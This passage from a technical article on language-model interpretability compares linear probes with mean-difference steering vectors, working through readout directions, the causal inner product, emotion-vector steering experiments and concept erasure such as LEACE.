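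*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) makes emotion vectors with another variant of the method in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. It averages the activations over nine stories per emotion, then removes the components that explain half the variance across 40 neutral stories. Its description of the method does not mention subtracting the average over emotions. Without that subtraction, a vector keeps whatever all the stories share, such as narrative form, unless removing the neutral components also removes it.

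Braun computed difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours and personality traits in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using random subsets of a set of 500 pairs of answers. For most of them, 150 pairs were enough to give a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector from all 500. But when Braun changed the form of the prompts, for instance by adding an instruction or a few examples, the vectors for the same behaviour pointed in clearly different directions. Using more pairs makes a vector more stable, but it still depends on the kind of text used to compute it.

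Another problem with filters is that a classifier with thousands of coordinates can fit peculiarities of its training texts. Anthropic's team also trained a logistic-regression probe to detect a character's lasting emotional state. Hollowell reports that the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and that its values on ordinary documents were very low. The team concluded that the probe had probably overfitted.

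## Does the direction that best detects a concept also change the model's behaviour?

The direction that best detects a concept often does not change the model's behaviour, or changes it less effectively than another direction. The filter w and the activation pattern a both describe how a model's activations relate to a label. The effect of adding a vector to those activations also depends on how the rest of the network responds, which neither w nor a describes. In most tests on language models, filters are better for detecting a concept and differences of means are better for steering towards it, but there are exceptions to both.

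### Filter, pattern and readout direction

A model computes numbers from its activations, such as the log-odds that the next word will be "terrified" rather than "calm". For any one of these numbers, the *readout direction*, g, lists how fast it changes as each activation coordinate rises and the others stay fixed. Adding a small vector v to the activations changes the number by about g·v, so a push of a given length has the most effect when it points along g. To find g, a researcher has to examine the later layers, either by calculating the gradient or by trying different pushes.

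In the first suppressor example, channel 1 recorded the signal plus a disturbance and channel 2 recorded only the disturbance. The filter was w = (1, −1) and the pattern was a = (1, 0). The table shows what adding each vector would do in three networks that read the channels differently.

| Readout direction g | Change from adding a | Change from adding w |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 2 |
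| (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |

The comparison slightly favours the filter w because it is about 1.4 times as long as the pattern a. If the two had equal lengths, the values in w's column would be 0.71, 1.41 and −0.71. Adding the pattern would then work better for the first network, which reads only channel 1, and adding the filter would work better for the second, which cancels the disturbance just as the best decoder does. The third network carries the fear signal, but its output depends only on the disturbance, which might be how formal the text is. Adding the pattern does nothing there, and adding the filter moves the output the wrong way.

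The activations and labels are the same in all three rows, so a researcher would get the same probe, pattern and accuracy each time and could not use them to tell the networks apart.

### Truthfulness and sentiment in three models

Sadeghi and Becker compared detection and steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They studied truthfulness using true and false answers to 817 questions, and sentiment using 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, slightly less than halfway through each model's layers.

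Earlier comparisons had mostly set one trained probe against the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between the two:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

This is the ridge rule from the discussion of penalties. When λ is small, the direction is close to a discriminant filter, and as λ grows, it turns towards the mean difference Δμ. They measured λ in units of τ, the average variance of a coordinate within a class, and tried 13 values from 0.001τ to 1000τ. They also tried Δμ itself as a direction.

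They scored detection by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering changed the gap in likelihood between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, they cut each review off after 24 words, added "Overall, the experience was", and measured how much steering changed the log-odds of positive against negative words.

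A strong enough push will change almost anything a model writes, so a fair comparison has to limit how much each push disrupts the model in general. Sadeghi and Becker measured how far each push shifted the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They then compared the directions, setting the strength of each so that all produced the same small shift.

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best when λ was near τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The strongest steering directions were closer to the mean difference, with λ at 10 to 316 times τ. Repeating the test at ten depths gave the same order in 59 of the 60 combinations.

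How much this mattered depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ steered 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference (99% to 111%), and some directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better.

The sentiment result depended on the texts. The probe used the first 120 words of each review, but the researchers steered the model on the shorter prompt. In a control experiment, they used the same prompt for both. They also removed an instruction from the truthfulness prompts so that the probing and steering texts matched there too. The table gives each steering effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect. The researchers chose the intermediate direction on one half of the test data and tested it on the other.

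| Concept and model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Intermediate direction, original texts | Intermediate direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
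| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With matched texts, the sentiment direction at λ = τ became a weak steering vector in every model, and the intermediate directions lost their advantage in two of the three. Part of Llama's drop occurred because its best probe moved to 32τ, so λ = τ was no longer its best detector. Gemma's truthfulness row changed in the opposite direction, mainly because the mean difference lost two-thirds of its effect once the instruction was removed. In all six combinations, the steering optimum was still closer to the mean difference than the detection optimum was.

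Sadeghi and Becker suggest a simple explanation, that only the part of a push along the mean difference, Δμ, changes the behaviour. At λ = τ, the directions have a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ, and the limit on side effects allows pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. This calculation predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations, although it underestimated the gains for sentiment in Llama and Qwen. So among the directions tested, the one the network responds to is usually close to Δμ. A much better direction could still exist, because all the tested ones come from the same Δμ and Σ.

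The gap was smaller for a third concept, "unknown". Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards it to see whether they would say "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. On questions where a model's wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next, the mean difference raised the rate of "I don't know" by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The best probe raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so some of the increase would come from steering in any direction.

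Filters and patterns also behave differently when transferred between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between the activations of each pair of models on neutral text. The map applies directly to a steering vector, which is a displacement, but a probe scores activations, so transferring it requires the transpose of the reverse map. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC, while steering with transferred mean differences had 44% to 93% of the effect of steering with the target's own. These percentages measure different things, and the maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, so this is only modest evidence that directions for detecting a concept are more similar across models than directions for steering it.

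### Why the mean difference is a good default, and when it fails

A blog post by the research group EleutherAI gives a theoretical reason to steer with the mean difference, Δμ. If g is known, the best push of a given length is along g. If g is unknown, and we assume only that a score based on it would predict the label better than a constant guess, then g·Δμ must be positive, so a push along Δμ is also partly a push along g. Otherwise, the average score would be no higher for texts with the concept than for texts without it, and using the score would not reduce the prediction error.

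Pushing along Δμ therefore always moves such a readout the right way, and no other direction guarantees this. In the suppressor example, a network with g = (1, 3) meets the condition because adding the pattern (1, 0) raises its output by 1. Adding the filter (1, −1) lowers the output by 2, since 1 − 3 = −2.

The guarantee does not cover the size of the effect, which may be tiny. It also fails for g = (0, 1), because that readout does not predict the label at all. Something similar seems to happen in real models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored 24 pairs of concepts by how well they lined up with the model's output layer. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, "continent" scored 0.70, and steering shifted the output probability by 0.77. Concepts involving odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering typically shifted the probability by less than 0.01. According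 to the paper, a model can represent a concept and still not respond to steering with its mean difference if the direction that separates the classes does not line up with the output.

A direction that detects a concept well can still steer a model badly, as a study of conflicting instructions shows. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models a system instruction, which normally comes from a developer, and a user instruction that contradicted it. For example, one asked for the answer in JSON, a data format, and the other asked for plain text. Llama-3.1-8B usually obeyed the user. The team looked for a direction that predicted which instruction the model would follow, then added it to try to make the model follow the system instruction.

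The steering experiment covered four kinds of conflict, with 768 responses for each setting. The compliance rate excludes broken text. This matters because one setting seemed to double compliance, but 98.3% of its responses were repetitive loops. Without steering, the model followed the system instruction in 13.2% of responses. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four logistic-regression probes, one for each kind of conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

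The best separator, which the paper calls "IID mass-mean", is a discriminant filter with the formula Σ⁻¹Δμ, not a difference of means as its name suggests. The vector that worked for steering was an average of filters, which is evidence against the idea that filters in general steer badly. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the plain mean difference, so their result is no evidence against using it.

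At a slightly lower strength, the four probes alone gave compliance rates of 11% to 26%, compared with 39.5% for their average. Averaging probably removes some of what each probe had learned about its own kind of conflict, including ways of cancelling noise that don't carry over to the others. Even the average failed in two of the eight test conditions, including one where the aim was to make the model write JSON when the user had asked for plain text.

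*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tests more directly whether probes put weight on directions that the network does not use. For each concept and layer, it finds the directions with the largest effect on later computation, then trains a probe that can use only those. The restricted probes steered better than ordinary ones, with a median improvement of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Their median accuracy at detecting the concept was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. Much of what an ordinary probe uses therefore helps it detect the concept but has little effect on later computation. The restricted probes often only matched the mean difference, which is much easier to compute.

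### The last layer, where the readout is known

At the end of a language model, g is not a mystery. The model stores a vector γ for every word in its vocabulary, and the score of a word is the product of that vector with the final activations, h. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore

h·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

so the readout direction for this choice is γ(queen) − γ(king). Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, average such differences over many word pairs to get a *measurement* direction for a concept, here male versus female. They describe it as an ideal probe, because it contains nothing about other concepts that merely tend to accompany this one. A trained probe might learn, for instance, that French texts in its data were more often about men.

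The measurement direction is usually not the best one to add, because adding it can change other concepts too. Suppose the readout for gender is (1, 0) and the readout for language is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) raises both outputs by 1. Adding (1, −1) raises gender by 1 and leaves language unchanged. Park and colleagues call a vector like (1, −1) the *intervention* direction. It must have a positive dot product with the concept's own readout and a dot product of zero with the readout of every concept that can vary independently of it.

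Finding it that way would require the readouts of a huge number of concepts. Park and colleagues get around this with an assumption about vocabulary. If someone picks a word at random and says that it is French, this reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. With one further simplifying choice, the assumption gives

intervention direction = Cov(γ)⁻¹ × measurement direction

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. The formula resembles the conversion by Haufe and colleagues, but it uses the inverse covariance of the word vectors instead of the covariance of the activations, and the result predicts what a push will do.

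The same matrix defines what Park and colleagues call a *causal inner product*, a way of measuring angles that makes independent concepts perpendicular. With these angles, the measurement and intervention directions become the same vector. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix and adjusting the activations to compensate would leave the model's probabilities exactly the same, but it would change the ordinary cosines between the model's directions. A low cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore does not prove that they concern different concepts.

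Park and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. After the words "Long live the", the unsteered model ranked "king" first. As they added more of the male-to-female intervention direction, "queen" moved to first and "king" dropped out of the top five. Adding this direction barely affected the choice between "king" and "King".

The theory covers only the final activations. Researchers usually steer in the middle of a model, where later layers still process the change and g can vary from one text to the next. None of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues studied was an emotion. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) extends this approach and proves that, given a suitable linear probe, a method called dual steering changes the target concept while changing the others as little as possible.

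### Steering with emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether their emotion vectors, which are differences of means with a partial correction for noise, affect Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated preferences. They described 64 activities and asked the model to choose between them in pairs. From its choices, they calculated an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each activity. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

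Before steering, the researchers measured how strongly each emotion vector was active while the model read about an activity. The activity's Elo score had a correlation of 0.71 with the activation of "blissful" and −0.74 with that of "hostile". The researchers then split the activities in half and, for one half only, added an emotion vector half as long as a typical activation vector to the model's activations.

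Adding the "blissful" direction raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would then win about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". When the experiment was repeated with 35 emotions, steering changed preferences more for emotions whose activation had correlated more strongly with preference (r = 0.85).

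This is good evidence that the vectors affect the model's stated preferences. The correlation of 0.85 is compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's results because the two studies compare different things. Sofroniew and colleagues used one vector per emotion and asked which *emotions* matter for preference. They did not test whether a different direction would detect or steer the same emotion better.

The 35 results are also not independent of one another. Emotion vectors differ most along a line from unpleasant to pleasant. If the network responded only to a vector's position on that line, pleasant emotions would correlate with preference and raise it, unpleasant ones would do the opposite, and the correlation across emotions would still be high. The high correlation therefore does not show that "blissful" has any effect that "happy" lacks.

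Probe weights can also change the emotional tone of a text. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber trained logistic-regression probes to distinguish joy from anger in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and used the weights as steering vectors. They gave the model only the prompt "Write one sentence", added the vectors at three layers, and generated 80 sentences, half steered towards joy and half towards anger. Three people who did not know which way each sentence had been steered rated them from 1 to 10.

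| | Steered towards joy | Steered towards anger |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone (1 = very negative, 10 = very positive) | 7.29 | 1.08 |
| Coherence (1 = unintelligible, 10 = natural) | 8.45 | 2.43 |

The difference in tone is very large, and the raters agreed closely. But the angry sentences were mostly gibberish, and about 40% of their recognisable words were swear words. The result for joy may not be due to steering, because the experiment had no unsteered sentences for comparison, and a chatbot asked for any sentence at all may well write a cheerful one.

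Choi and Weber suspected that the anger vector pushed the activations into a region the model never normally reaches. They had found that the emotions lie along a curve, with neutral text at the bend. For half of the sentences in each group, they therefore combined a step from the opposite emotion to neutral with a step from neutral to the target, instead of taking the direct route. This made somewhat more of the angry words recognisable but did not improve coherence (2.40, versus 2.47 for the direct route). They suggest that safety training may also have made angry states harder for the model to express.

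Choi and Weber used only filters as steering vectors, so their experiment cannot show whether a mean difference would have produced coherent anger. They also used the same steering strength for both emotions without tuning it, so a lower strength might have helped.

### Deleting a direction

Researchers also test what information a model uses by removing it from the model's activations. For example, they can train a probe for an emotion and delete the probe's direction, so that the probe gives every text the same score. This can leave most of the information about the emotion in place, so if the output keeps its emotional tone, that doesn't show that the model never relied on the information.

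In the example with weights of (1, 2), channel 1 had a mean difference of 3 and channel 2 had none. Deleting the direction (1, 2) leaves the perpendicular combination, 2x₁ − x₂. Its mean difference is 2 × 3 = 6 and its noise variance is

4 × 1.02 + 0.15 − 4 × (−0.30) = 5.43

so d′ is 6/√5.43, or about 2.57. A new decoder trained on what is left would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 99% before the deletion. Deleting the direction of the mean difference, (1, 0), leaves only channel 2, and accuracy falls to 50%.

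*LEACE* (2023) proves that this holds in general. Some linear predictor does better than a constant guess if and only if the two classes have different average activations. Replacing each text's activations with the average for its class never increases a linear predictor's error, as long as the measure of error is convex, as the standard ones for training classifiers are. If the averages are equal, the predictor then gives every text the same output, so it can't do better than a constant guess.

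It follows that a linear edit erases a two-class concept only if it removes the mean difference. Many edits do so, and the LEACE method picks the one that changes the activations least. With two classes and activations that average zero, it comes down to

x_new = x − a(w·x)/(w·a)

The filter estimates how much of the signal is present, and the edit subtracts that amount along the pattern. In the example, w·x is x₁ + 2x₂ and w·a is 1, so channel 2 stays as it was and channel 1 becomes

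x₁ − (x₁ + 2x₂) = −2x₂

This is the noise in channel 1 that can be predicted from channel 2. The edit removes the signal and keeps as much of the rest as it can. The average squared change is 2.67, compared with 3.27 for setting channel 1 to zero. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that deleting a steering vector gives the same result as LEACE when the channels have zero mean, are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

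Erasing a concept in this sense does not remove every trace of it. In the earlier example where the label was the product of two channels, both classes have the same averages, but a nonlinear decoder would still classify every case correctly. Even a linear score can remain informative by some measures. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose that calm texts always score 0, while frightened texts score −1 three-quarters of the time and 3 otherwise. Both groups average 0, but a random calm text scores higher than a random frightened one 75% of the time.

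Erasure is a better causal test when it removes the mean difference, but removing it also removes whatever accompanies the emotion in the texts. If erasing "afraid" makes a model less cautious, the reason could be that the model lost its representation of danger rather than fear.

### What a steering effect leaves open

Steering can show that the rest of the network responds to a vector, but not that the vector affects the model's behaviour without steering. Suppose a model has a third channel that is always zero in ordinary text but would raise the output if it increased. Steering along that channel would always raise the output, even though the channel had never influenced anything the model wrote. The incoherent anger sentences may be a milder case, in which steering produced activations that ordinary text never does.

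The preference experiment is stronger in this respect, because the emotion vectors were already active to different degrees for different activities before any steering. But those activations could partly be a by-product. Reading about fraud might activate "hostile" and separately make the model reject the activity. Steering shows that adding a large amount of the "hostile" vector is enough to lower an activity's score. To measure how much the ordinary activation contributes, researchers would have to remove it, or replace it with the value from another activity, and see how much the preference changes.
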